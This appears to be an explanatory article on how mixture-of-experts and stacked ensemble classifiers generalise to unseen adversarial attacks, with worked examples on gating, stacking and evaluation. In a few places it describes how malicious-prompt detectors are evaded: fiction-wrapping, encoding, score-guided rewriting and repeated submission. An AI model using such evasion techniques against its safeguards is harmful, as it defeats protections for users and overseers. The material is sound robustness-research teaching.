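# How mixture-of-experts and stacked ensemble classifiers generalise to unseen adversarial inputs

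## Classifiers built from several learners, and attacks they have not seen

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. Most classifiers consist of one trained model. Others combine several, on the theory that different models make different mistakes and so should be harder to fool together. This matters most in security, where attackers search for inputs that the system will misclassify and may use kinds of attack that its builders did not prepare for.

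Each model inside such a system is a *base learner*. In a *mixture of experts*, the base learners are called experts, and a trained component called the *gate*, or router, weights or selects them for each input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced this design, with a training procedure that split a vowel-discrimination task into subtasks, each of which a very simple network could solve. A *stacked ensemble* instead has a *meta-learner*, a second-level model that takes the base learners' outputs as input and produces the final label. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) proposed this approach and trained the second model on the base learners' predictions for data held out of their own training. A plain ensemble combines the outputs by a fixed rule, such as averaging or voting, with no gate or meta-learner.

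A *specialist* is a base learner trained on only one attack type, one dataset, or some of the classes. A *generalist* is trained on all the attack types or data available. "Expert" and "specialist" are not synonyms. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner, 2024) built a mixture for driving scenes with one expert trained on city streets and one on highways, so the experts specialised in types of road, not types of attack. When the gate and the experts train together from the start, the experts may not divide the work in any way a person could name.

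### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each label $k$, outputs the label with the highest score, and correctly labels the input $x$ as $c$. In the definition of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, a valid input $z$ is an adversarial example if

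$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ is a distance measure and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. Both are part of the *threat model*, the set of assumptions about what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. A "white-box" attacker has full access to the model's weights, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

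The best-known adversarial input comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the image network GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon.

For images, researchers usually measure the change $\delta = z - x$ with one of three norms. The $l_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the $l_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the $l_\infty$ norm is the largest single change. An image of only four pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, is enough to show how they differ:

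| Change to the four pixels | $l_1$ | $l_2$ | $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.04, 0.04, −0.04, 0.04) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| (0.10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An $l_\infty$ limit of 0.05 allows the changes in the top and middle rows but not the bottom one. An $l_1$ limit of 0.10 allows those in the top and bottom rows but not the middle one. So an $l_\infty$ limit lets an attacker spread faint noise over the whole picture, while an $l_1$ limit favours strong changes to a few pixels, and a classifier that resists one kind of attack may fail against the other. On real images, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses limits of 75 for $l_1$, 2 for $l_2$ and 4/255 for $l_\infty$, and describes them as standard. The last limit is a fraction of 255 because a picture stored with 8 bits per value has 255 steps from dark to light, and the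 attacker may move each value by up to four steps.

Many attacks fit none of these norms. An attacker can rotate a picture, warp it, shift its colours or cover it with artificial fog. Text has no obvious way to measure distance, so attacks on prompt detectors are usually named after the operation the attacker performs, such as rewording or encoding.

Three attacks on images recur in the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the image back whenever a step exceeds the limit on how much the image may change. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks, two of them self-adjusting versions of PGD, and counts the classifier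 as correct on an input only if all four fail.

A classifier's measured robust accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of attack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models.

The standard defence is *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

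$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the change within the allowed set $S$ that gives the highest loss $L$ for the input $x$ with true label $y$. The outer part is the training, which chooses the parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the network on the attacked versions, and repeats. If the worst-case loss on an input is small, no change in $S$ will fool the classifier on that input. This guarantee does not cover changes outside $S$, and an attack type missing from training is by definition outside $S$.

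Szegedy and colleagues also built adversarial examples against one network for handwritten digits and tested them on five others. The error on the other networks ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. An attack is said to *transfer* when it is built against one model and succeeds on another. If transfer between base learners is low, a combined classifier still has a sound one to rely on, but if it is high, they all misclassify the same altered image and the gate has no good expert to pick.

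### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers call attacks unseen, unforeseen or novel in at least four situations, and a defence that does well in one can do badly in another.

| What is new | Image example | Prompt example |
|---|---|---|
| The input, under a known attack | The builders train against PGD with an $l_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and test with the same attack on fresh photographs | A detector has trained on harmful requests in a certain encoding and meets a different request in that encoding |
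| The strength of a known attack | The attacker uses the same method with a limit of 12/255 | Training prompts bury the request in a paragraph of harmless text; the attacker uses twenty pages |
| The type of attack | The attacker warps the image instead of adding noise | The detector knows encodings, and the attacker wraps the request in a piece of fiction |
| The attacker's knowledge of the defence | The attacker adjusts the pixels until the gate selects an expert that then errs | The attacker rewrites a prompt repeatedly, guided by the meta-learner's score, until it falls below the alarm threshold |

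Testing on new inputs under a known attack measures ordinary generalisation. So does testing with a better search inside the same limit, such as AutoAttack after training with PGD, because the set of allowed changes is the same. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* presents its test perturbations as unseen during training, but one of them is $l_\infty$ noise with a limit of 4/255, which the models in that study had trained against. The $l_\infty$ score, unlike the scores on $l_1$ and $l_2$ noise, is therefore not evidence about new attack types.

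Attack strength needs its own row because weak attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained an image network against $l_2$ noise and then attacked it with elastic warping. The network seemed to resist slight warping, although it had not been trained on it, but this resistance disappeared under heavier warping. They therefore test each attack at six strengths, calibrated so that the weakest does little harm and the strongest nearly defeats even a network trained against that attack.

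A *held-out attack* is a type of attack that the builders use only for testing, never for training or tuning. Kang and colleagues assembled six, including artificial fog and snow, and advise against training on any of them. They score a model on each attack relative to a network trained against that attack, and a score of 100 means the model matches that network. As they raised the strength of $l_\infty$ noise in training from 4 to 32, the score against $l_\infty$ noise rose from 72 to 88, while the average over the six held-out attacks fell from 42 to 32. So robustness to the known attack is a poor proxy for robustness to new ones, and past some point one falls as the other rises.

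An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and each attack had to be tailored to its target. A gate or a meta-learner gives an adaptive attacker another component to target. If a tester prepares fog images against some other model and then shows them to a mixture, the test covers a new attack type but does not deliberately target the gate, so a good result does not show that the mixture would withstand an adaptive attack.

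### Measuring robustness

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a given attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of attack inputs that the classifier misclassifies. The two add up to 100% when computed on the same inputs, but many papers compute the success rate only over inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. By that measure, a classifier with 90% accuracy on clean inputs and 45% under attack has a success rate of 50%, not 55%.

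Evaluating a detector also requires its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, because a detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Combining detectors can also lower the attack success rate simply by flagging more inputs. Suppose five specialists each flag 1% of harmless messages, and the system raises an alarm whenever any one of them does. If their false alarms never coincide, the system flags 5% of harmless messages. It will also catch more attacks than any specialist alone, but a single detector would catch more too if its threshold were lowered, so two detectors are comparable only at the same false positive rate.

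Facing several attacks brings in another measure. Take ten inputs, all of which a classifier labels correctly when nobody interferes, and two attacks, A and B:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| Under attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
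| Under both | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on three of ten inputs, with no input in common. Robust accuracy is 70% under each attack, and so is the average. But an attacker who can choose between A and B needs only one of them to work, and so succeeds on six of the ten inputs. The remaining 40% is the *union accuracy*, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every attack in a stated set. If both attacks had succeeded on the same three inputs, the union accuracy would have been 70%. It can never exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack in the set. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define both the average error and this worst-case error, and regard the worst case as the more natural measure for security.

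The gap can be far wider than in the toy example. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a network against $l_2$ noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 91% of clean images correctly and 70% under the $l_2$ attack it had trained on. Under three attacks absent from its training, accuracy was 45% (a colour shift), 28% ($l_\infty$ noise) and 2% (StAdv, a spatial distortion). The average accuracy over all four attacks was 36%, but the union accuracy was 1.2%.

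### A fair test of specialists against a generalist

If training against one attack leaves a network open to others, a builder could train one network per attack and use a gate to choose which networks handle each input. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) applies this idea to classifiers of nodes in a graph. It aims for each attacked input to have some subset of experts that the attack leaves unaffected, and for the gate to send the input to them. This may not work for an attack that nobody trained for, because there may be no unaffected expert and the gate has had no examples from which to learn where to send such inputs.

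Without a reliable gate, specialists can do worse together than their individual scores suggest. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a single type of change, may be robust to neither. Suppose an input carries attack A. The specialist for A gives the correct label a probability of 0.60, but the specialist for B is confidently wrong and gives it 0.05. Their average is 0.325, so with two possible labels the system chooses the wrong one. The same can happen under attack B with the roles reversed.

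Whether specialists cope better than a generalist therefore has to be tested by experiment. A fair comparison requires, first, that the generalist train on all the clean and attacked inputs that the specialists receive between them. If specialists in $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ noise beat a network trained on $l_\infty$ noise alone, the result shows only that training on more attack types helps.

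They also need equal numbers of parameters. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label clean images, and in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* larger networks were consistently more robust. A mixture of several experts is a large network, so a baseline the size of one expert is at a disadvantage. In the driving-scene study by Pavlitska and colleagues, the best mixture scored 13.0 under FGSM and a single model scored 8.3, on a 100-point scale that measures the overlap between predicted and true regions of the image. The single model had trained on both kinds of road, so the data were even, but it had the architecture of one expert, while the mixture had two experts and a gate. Size may therefore explain some of the difference. Where a gate runs only a few experts per input, the mixture's total parameter count differs from the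 number it uses on any one input, and a careful study would compare it against a generalist of each size.

Equal computation is harder to arrange, because a generalist can be trained in several ways that take very different amounts of time. Dai and colleagues needed 8.7 hours to train against $l_2$ noise alone. They tried several recipes for training from scratch against four attacks. One generated all four attacks for every image and trained on the worst; it took 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37%. Another drew one attack at random for each batch, took 13 hours and reached 31%. Giving the specialists ample computation and the generalist the faster recipe therefore partly determines the result. The generalist should get as much computation as the specialists and the gate or meta-learner use in total. At test time, the attacker should have the same budget against both systems and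 should attack each system as a whole.

The test then has to use attacks that were held out from every trained part. If the gate was tuned on foggy images, fog is not a held-out attack, even if no expert was trained on it. The same applies if foggy images were used to train a meta-learner, set an alarm threshold or decide when to stop training. One held-out attack is not enough. The network that Dai and colleagues trained on $l_2$ noise scored 45% against the colour shift and 2% against StAdv, so it would look moderately robust to new attacks or defenceless, depending on which one was used. Holding out each attack type in turn, at several strengths, and reporting the union score as well as the individual scores guards against a lucky choice of attack.

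Another useful comparison is an ensemble of generalists with as many members as there are specialists and the same method of combining their outputs. If the specialists beat the single generalist, the cause might be their narrow training or just the effect of combining several networks. If the generalist ensemble scores as well as the specialists, narrow training contributed nothing to the improvement.

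## How inputs are assigned to learners and their outputs combined

The builder of a combined classifier must decide which base learners run on each input and how to combine their outputs into one answer. Simple designs fix both choices in advance, while others train a gate or a meta-learner to make them. In the formulas below, $p_j(x)$ is the score that base learner $j$ out of $m$ gives to input $x$, from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly an attack). The system raises an alarm when the combined score $p(x)$ is above 0.5. With more than two labels, the averaging and weighting formulas apply to each label's score separately, and the system outputs the label with the highest combined score.

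### Fixed rules

The simplest rule is the average:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j(x).$$

A majority vote turns each score into a yes or no and counts them, which discards how confident each learner was. The two rules often have almost the same error rate, and both work well when most learners are right about most inputs.

Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, tested voting with a decision tree, a naive Bayes model and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets. The vote beat the best single learner on the seven datasets where the three learners were closest in accuracy, and did worse than the best learner on the other three. The most extreme case was a dataset of vowel sounds, where the nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 2.6%, the other two had 22.7% and 51.0%, and the vote had 13.0%. Ensembles of specialists in different attack types resemble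 the vowel case by design, since on any given attack one specialist should be good and the rest may be poor. Some designs try to reduce this problem by adding a generalist to the vote, as in an ensemble of class specialists that Pavlitska and colleagues describe.

The maximum, $p(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$, raises an alarm if any learner does. This suits specialists better because one competent learner is enough, but it also passes on every learner's false alarms.

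A system can also draw a random subset $S_x$ of $n$ learners for each input and average only those:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in S_x} p_j(x).$$

Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, use a random selection of learners to detect malicious prompts, with the option of letting a router choose one of them. Random selection saves computation, and over many draws the mean score approaches the plain average of all the learners' scores. However, a single draw may leave out the only learner that recognises the attack. If the system draws three of nine learners at random, it includes that learner only a third of the time.

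### Gates and routers

A gate replaces the equal weights of the average with weights that depend on the input. In soft gating,

$$p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j(x)\,p_j(x), \qquad g_j(x) = \frac{e^{h_j(x)}}{\sum_{l} e^{h_l(x)}},$$

where $h_j(x)$ is the gate's raw score for expert $j$. The formula on the right, known as the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The gate can be as simple as one trained matrix $W_g$ that multiplies the input, so that $h(x) = xW_g$.

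Soft gating runs every expert on every input, which takes a lot of computation when there are many experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, therefore kept only the $k$ highest raw scores and set the others to $-\infty$ before applying the softmax. The discarded experts get a weight of exactly zero and need not run. With $k=2$, the raw scores above become weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. During training, they also added random noise to the raw scores so that inputs would spread over more experts. The network learned how much noise to add for each expert.

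Top-$k$ routing makes the output jump when two experts swap places at the cut-off. Shazeer and colleagues acknowledged these jumps and saw no trouble from them in practice, but their tasks were language modelling and translation, with no attacker searching for inputs near a jump. With $k=1$ in this formula, the classification loss does not train the gate, because the one remaining weight is always 1 whatever its raw score. Applying the softmax before discarding the other experts can avoid this.

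In large networks the experts are usually parts of a layer. Shazeer and colleagues placed up to thousands of small networks between two layers of a language model, and the gate selected among them separately at each position in the text. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) did something similar for images in *Robust Experts*, replacing a block of layers near the end of a network with several parallel copies and a gate. Such an expert receives and returns intermediate features, so it makes no class prediction that could be averaged or put to a vote. All the experts also share the layers before the gate, so an attack that distorts the features there reaches whichever expert the gate selects.

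Routing between whole models avoids sharing initial layers among the experts. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) starts from networks trained against different norms, samples further networks along a curve between them in parameter space, and sends each input to a single expert. Routing between whole models doesn't always save computation. In the driving-scene study by Pavlitska and colleagues, both experts have to run before the gate can choose between them, because the gate reads features that they compute.

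That study also compared a trained gate with fixed rules, and the gate's advantage depended on its design and on the attack. On the same 100-point overlap scale as before, and with the stronger of the two network types on attacked images, the scores were:

| System | No attack | FGSM | One noise pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two experts | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | 40.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
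| Gate with one weight per expert | 42.9 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Gate with one weight per expert and class, plus an extra trained layer | 44.3 | 13.0 | 1.1 |

Averaging did poorly on clean images because it gave the highway expert, which scored only 20.5 by itself on the mixed test set, the same weight as the urban expert, which scored 42.5. Under FGSM, the plain gate did slightly worse than the maximum. The most elaborate gate did best under FGSM but worst against the shared noise pattern.

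A more explicit kind of router is a classifier that names the attack type and then calls the matching specialist:

$$\hat{t}(x) = \arg\max_t q_t(x), \qquad p(x) = p_{\hat{t}(x)}(x),$$

where $q_t(x)$ is the probability that the input carries attack type $t$. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, study this task of sorting adversarial examples by type. The builder trains the classifier on labelled attacks, so its mistakes on known types are easy to count. But the probabilities over the known types add up to 1 for any input at all, and a new attack therefore gets one of the old names, possibly with high confidence. Adding a label for "none of these" helps only if the builder has examples that resemble the new attack.

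### Stacking

A common choice of meta-learner is logistic regression,

$$p(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,p_j(x)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with trained weights $w_j$ and intercept $b$. Unlike a gate's weights, these stay the same for every input. The standard training procedure, which Ting and Witten set out, goes as follows:

1. Split the training set into $J$ parts, or folds.
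2. For each fold, train every base learner on the other $J-1$ folds and record its scores on the fold left out.
3. Train the meta-learner to predict the true labels from these out-of-fold scores.
4. Train the base learners again on the whole training set, and use these versions for new inputs.

Steps 1 and 2 are included because a learner's performance on its own training data is a poor guide to its reliability on new inputs. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. For a training input, that example is the input itself, so the classifier is never wrong. Suppose it is right on 70% of new inputs, while a second learner is right on 85% of both training and new inputs. A meta-learner trained on in-sample scores relies on the nearest-neighbour classifier because it appears perfect. Out-of-fold scores instead reflect the two learners' accuracies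 on new inputs, 70% and 85%.

By default, *StackingClassifier* in the Python library scikit-learn trains its final model on out-of-fold scores. It also accepts base learners that the user has already trained, but according to the documentation, there is "a very high risk of overfitting" if they were trained on the same data as the final model.

The procedure is slow for networks that need adversarial training. Three base learners and ten folds require 33 training runs. Dai and colleagues needed 8.7 hours to train one network against $l_2$ noise. At that rate, the 33 runs would take 287 hours, compared with 26 hours to train all three learners once. Deep-learning researchers usually set aside one validation set instead, and *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) fits the ensemble weights on such a set. This still meets the essential condition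 that no base learner has trained on the inputs used to fit the meta-learner.

Wolpert described stacking as a way to deduce the biases of the base learners and correct for them. In Ting and Witten's experiments, for example, the meta-learner for a dataset of DNA sequences gave naive Bayes a weight of 0.72 for one class and the other two learners 0.15 and 0.12. For another class the weights were much closer, at 0.43, 0.23 and 0.36. On the vowel data, stacking relied almost entirely on the nearest-neighbour classifier and had an error rate of 2.5%, compared with 13.0% for voting.

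Stacking with a linear meta-learner beat the best single learner on nine of the ten datasets and tied on the tenth, but only when the base learners passed on probabilities and not just labels. Using probabilities also creates a security risk, because an adversarial attack can make a network confidently wrong, and that confidence can push the meta-learner towards the same wrong answer.

The theoretical guarantee for stacking also doesn't cover new types of attack. The Super Learner, a form of stacking from biostatistics, usually chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and give the lowest out-of-fold error. With enough data, it performs at least as well as the best base learner. But *Super Learner* (Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez, 2026) states that this assumes all the observations come independently from one probability distribution. *Practical considerations for specifying a super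 learner* (2022) likewise describes cross-validation as estimating performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. A new attack type comes from a different distribution. If a specialist was right on 95% of the attacks in the out-of-fold data, its large weight reflects that mix of attacks and may be badly wrong for a different mix.

Each cross-validation fold could contain one attack type instead of a random sample. The meta-learner would then learn from scores on attacks that the base learners had not trained on. This works for base learners that train on many attack types, but a learner that specialises in one type would have no training data when that type is left out.

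### Three specialists and one new attack

Suppose a detector has three specialists, each trained on a different attack type. An attack of a fourth type gets scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, so the first specialist happens to detect it. A harmless input gets 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The gate gives the specialists weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on both inputs. The meta-learner is a logistic regression with a weight of 2 on each specialist's score and an intercept of −2.5.

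| Rule | New attack | Harmless input | What the rule assumes about a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.47 | 0.27 | The specialists that recognise an attack outweigh those that do not |
| Majority vote | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | More than half of the specialists are right |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 | At least one specialist recognises an attack, and none scores a harmless input highly |
| Random pair, averaged | 0.60, 0.55 or 0.25 | 0.35, 0.35 or 0.10 | Most pairs include a specialist that recognises the attack |
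| Soft gate | 0.28 | 0.15 | The gate's weights remain right for inputs unlike those in its training |
| Top-1 routing | 0.20 | 0.10 | The selected specialist is competent, since no other can correct it |
| Logistic meta-learner | 0.57 | 0.29 | The specialists are as reliable as they were on the training data |

At a threshold of 0.5, the maximum and the meta-learner both catch the attack, but only the maximum raises a false alarm. The random pair catches the attack on two draws out of three. But if the system draws a new pair for every submission, an attacker who submits the same input five times has an 87% chance of getting it through at least once.

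The meta-learner weights the three scores equally, so its success here doesn't depend on any information about the individual specialists. Its score passes 0.5 exactly when the average of the three passes 0.417, which makes it equivalent to the average with a lower threshold. Every rule in the table except the vote scores the attack above the harmless input, provided the same random pair is used for both. The average would have separated the two inputs with a threshold of 0.4, the maximum with 0.7 and the soft gate with 0.2. But the builder has to set the threshold beforehand, using known attacks, and cannot know which value will suit the next one.

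The meta-learner's weights depend on the training attacks, and unequal weights change the outcome. If the third specialist had been the most reliable on those attacks, the meta-learner might have learned weights of 1, 1 and 4. With the same intercept, it would give the new attack 0.38 and miss it. With weights of 4, 1 and 1, it would give the attack 0.83, but it would also give the harmless input 0.52 and raise a false alarm.

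A meta-learner has one advantage over averages, gates and the maximum, which is that its combined score can exceed the highest individual score. Under the other rules, three scores of 0.45 never raise an alarm. The logistic meta-learner with equal weights combines them into 0.55 because it treats three moderate scores as stronger evidence than any one of them. If all three specialists give the new attack a score of 0.1, no rule in the table catches it.

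### How a gate learns its weights

In the example, the gate put a weight of 0.8 on a specialist that scored the attack at only 0.2. An error like this can arise even when training has gone well. When the gate and the experts train together, the loss $L$ changes with the gate's raw scores and with the experts' outputs as follows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} = g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\,(p_j - p), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} = g_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}.$$

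For an attack in the training set, the loss falls as the combined score $p$ rises. By the formula on the left, training therefore raises the gate's raw score for each expert that did better than the combination and lowers it for each one that did worse. The gate learns how to weight the experts on different inputs, but only from inputs in the training set. An attack type missing from that set contributes nothing to either formula. The gate still assigns weights for it, because a softmax always produces weights, and these depend on what the new attack has in common with familiar inputs. If it superficially resembles the third specialist's attack type, the third specialist gets the weight. A meta-learner has the same limitation, because no row of its training table contains scores for the new attack.

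The formula on the right explains a different problem. Each expert's correction is proportional to its weight, so an expert with a weight of 0.8 learns eight times as fast from an input as one with 0.1. It improves sooner, the gate gives it more weight, and it improves faster still. Shazeer and colleagues found that their gate tended to settle on the same few experts for this reason, a failure known as routing collapse. They countered it with an extra loss. For each batch of inputs $X$, they added up the weights that each expert received and penalised unequal totals:

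$$I_j = \sum_{x \in X} g_j(x), \qquad L_{\text{importance}} = w \cdot \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } I_1,\dots,I_m}{\text{mean of } I_1,\dots,I_m}\right)^{2},$$

where the builder sets $w$ by hand. With 100 inputs and four experts, totals of 25 each give a penalty of zero, and totals of 85, 5, 5 and 5 give $1.92w$. Equal totals can still hide unequal workloads, since one expert may receive a few inputs with large weights and another many inputs with small ones. Shazeer and colleagues therefore added a second loss on the number of inputs per expert.

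*A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a common alternative that covers both:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = m \sum_{j=1}^{m} D_j P_j,$$

where $D_j$ is the share of inputs sent to expert $j$ and $P_j$ is the gate's average probability for it. With four experts, an even split gives 1, and sending everything to one expert with full confidence gives 4.

Balancing losses do not always prevent collapse under adversarial training. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska and colleagues trained image networks against PGD with two balancing losses. The networks trained with the switch loss still collapsed, while a loss based on the entropy of the average weights kept more experts in use. When the researchers switched off the gate in the collapsed networks and sent every image through one fixed expert, some experts withstood PGD better than the complete system. In the networks with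 4 and 16 experts, the best of them reached a robust accuracy of about 25%, and the gain over an ordinary network was up to 7.5 percentage points. The researchers suggest that these experts became robust because they had received most of the adversarial training. So even against the attack used in training, the gate did not reliably select the most robust expert.

A gate that assigned inputs at random would balance the load, so a balanced load does not show that inputs reach the right expert. Balancing can also work against specialisation by attack type. If there are four experts and one attack type makes up 5% of the training inputs, an expert reserved for that type would handle 5% of the load. The balancing loss would push its share towards 25%, adding unrelated inputs.

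Builders can avoid some of these problems by training the experts first and the gate afterwards, as in the driving-scene study. They then know what each expert is for, but the experts cannot adapt to the gate. *Divided We Fall* (2025) trains everything together on batches that mix clean and attacked images. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found that gates and experts adapt poorly to each other in ordinary adversarial training, and it trains the two alternately.

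Jointly trained experts may divide the work in any way that improves the final labels, because the classification loss depends only on those labels. In the language models of Shazeer and colleagues, experts specialised by syntax and meaning. Designers sometimes impose a different division themselves. *ReMoE*, a design for image transformers, has experts for the whole image, its centre and its regions. Jithin S., Anvin Mariya P. B. and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task Mixture of Experts Framework for Malware Classification*, use separate gates for detecting malware, naming its family and recognising packed files. Training on several attack types does not guarantee that experts will specialise by attack type. According to the abstract of *RoME*, ordinary gates learn nearly identical routing for all of them.

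*Backdoor or Manipulation?* uses strong disagreement among the experts, which can be measured without attack labels, as a sign that an input has been tampered with. It trains the gate to shift weight towards experts whose outputs differ from the original prediction. In the three-specialist example, this would give more weight to the specialist that scored the new attack at 0.9, but it could equally give more weight to the one that scored the harmless input at 0.6. An attack that caused the same error in all three specialists would produce no disagreement.

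## What theory establishes about combined classifiers

Most theory about combined classifiers concerns how much the output can change when an attacker changes the input slightly, and whether combining several learners increases or reduces that change. A few results address attacks that the builders did not foresee, and each needs a substantial extra assumption.

### The gradient of a gated mixture

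As before, a soft-gated mixture outputs $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\,f_j(x)$, but $f_j(x)$ can now be any number that expert $j$ outputs, not only a score between 0 and 1. The gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction that raises the output fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. By the product rule,

$$\nabla f = \sum_j g_j \nabla f_j + \sum_j f_j \nabla g_j .$$

Because the weights always add up to 1, $\sum_j \nabla g_j = 0$. Subtracting $f$ times this zero gives

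$$\nabla f = \underbrace{\sum_j g_j \nabla f_j}_{\text{expert term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j (f_j - f)\, \nabla g_j}_{\text{routing term}} .$$

The expert term is a weighted average of the experts' gradients, so it is never longer than the longest of them. The routing term comes from the gate shifting weight between experts. It is zero where the gate's weights stay constant, and also where the experts all agree, because every $f_j$ then equals $f$. It is large where the experts disagree and a small change to the input shifts a lot of weight between them.

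With two experts and a gate with raw scores $h_j(x) = s_j \cdot x$, the routing term becomes $g_1 g_2 (f_1 - f_2)(s_1 - s_2)$. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, point to the routing boundary, where both weights are 0.5 and $g_1 g_2$ reaches its maximum of 1/4. Suppose one expert always gives 0.9, the other always gives 0.1, and $s_1 - s_2$ has length 10. At the boundary the output is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2. If the first expert is the one that gives 0.9, an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 along $s_1 - s_2$ raises the output to 0.68, although neither expert's score has changed. Where the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, the slope is only 0.08. The slope is also small at the boundary if the experts nearly agree. For example, it is 0.25 if their scores are 0.6 and 0.5.

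Top-1 routing turns this slope into a jump, here from 0.9 to 0.1. Away from the boundary, the selected expert has a constant weight of 1 and the routing term is zero. A gradient-based attack such as PGD therefore gets no information about where the boundary is and may miss a nearby jump. So a good score under PGD is weaker evidence of robustness for a top-1 mixture than for an ordinary network.

Switching between whole models can break a robustness guarantee even when every model has one. Mangal (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied cascades, which try several models in turn and return the first answer that comes with a certificate, a proof that no change to the input within a given radius alters that model's label. Suppose model A labels an image "cat" with a certificate. If the image is altered within that radius, A still answers "cat", but it may have no certificate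 for the altered image. The cascade then moves on to model B, which may answer "dog". If it does, the cascade was not robust at the original image, although it reported a certificate there.

### When separate experts are smoother than one model

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the highest rate at which its output can change. With a constant of 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. Puigcerver and colleagues start from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which implies that a function with $P$ parameters that fits $N$ training points in $D$ dimensions has a Lipschitz constant of at least about $\sqrt{ND/P}$. More parameters therefore permit a smoother function, though they do not guarantee one. A mixture with top-$k$ routing adds parameters with little extra computation, and these might make it more robust.

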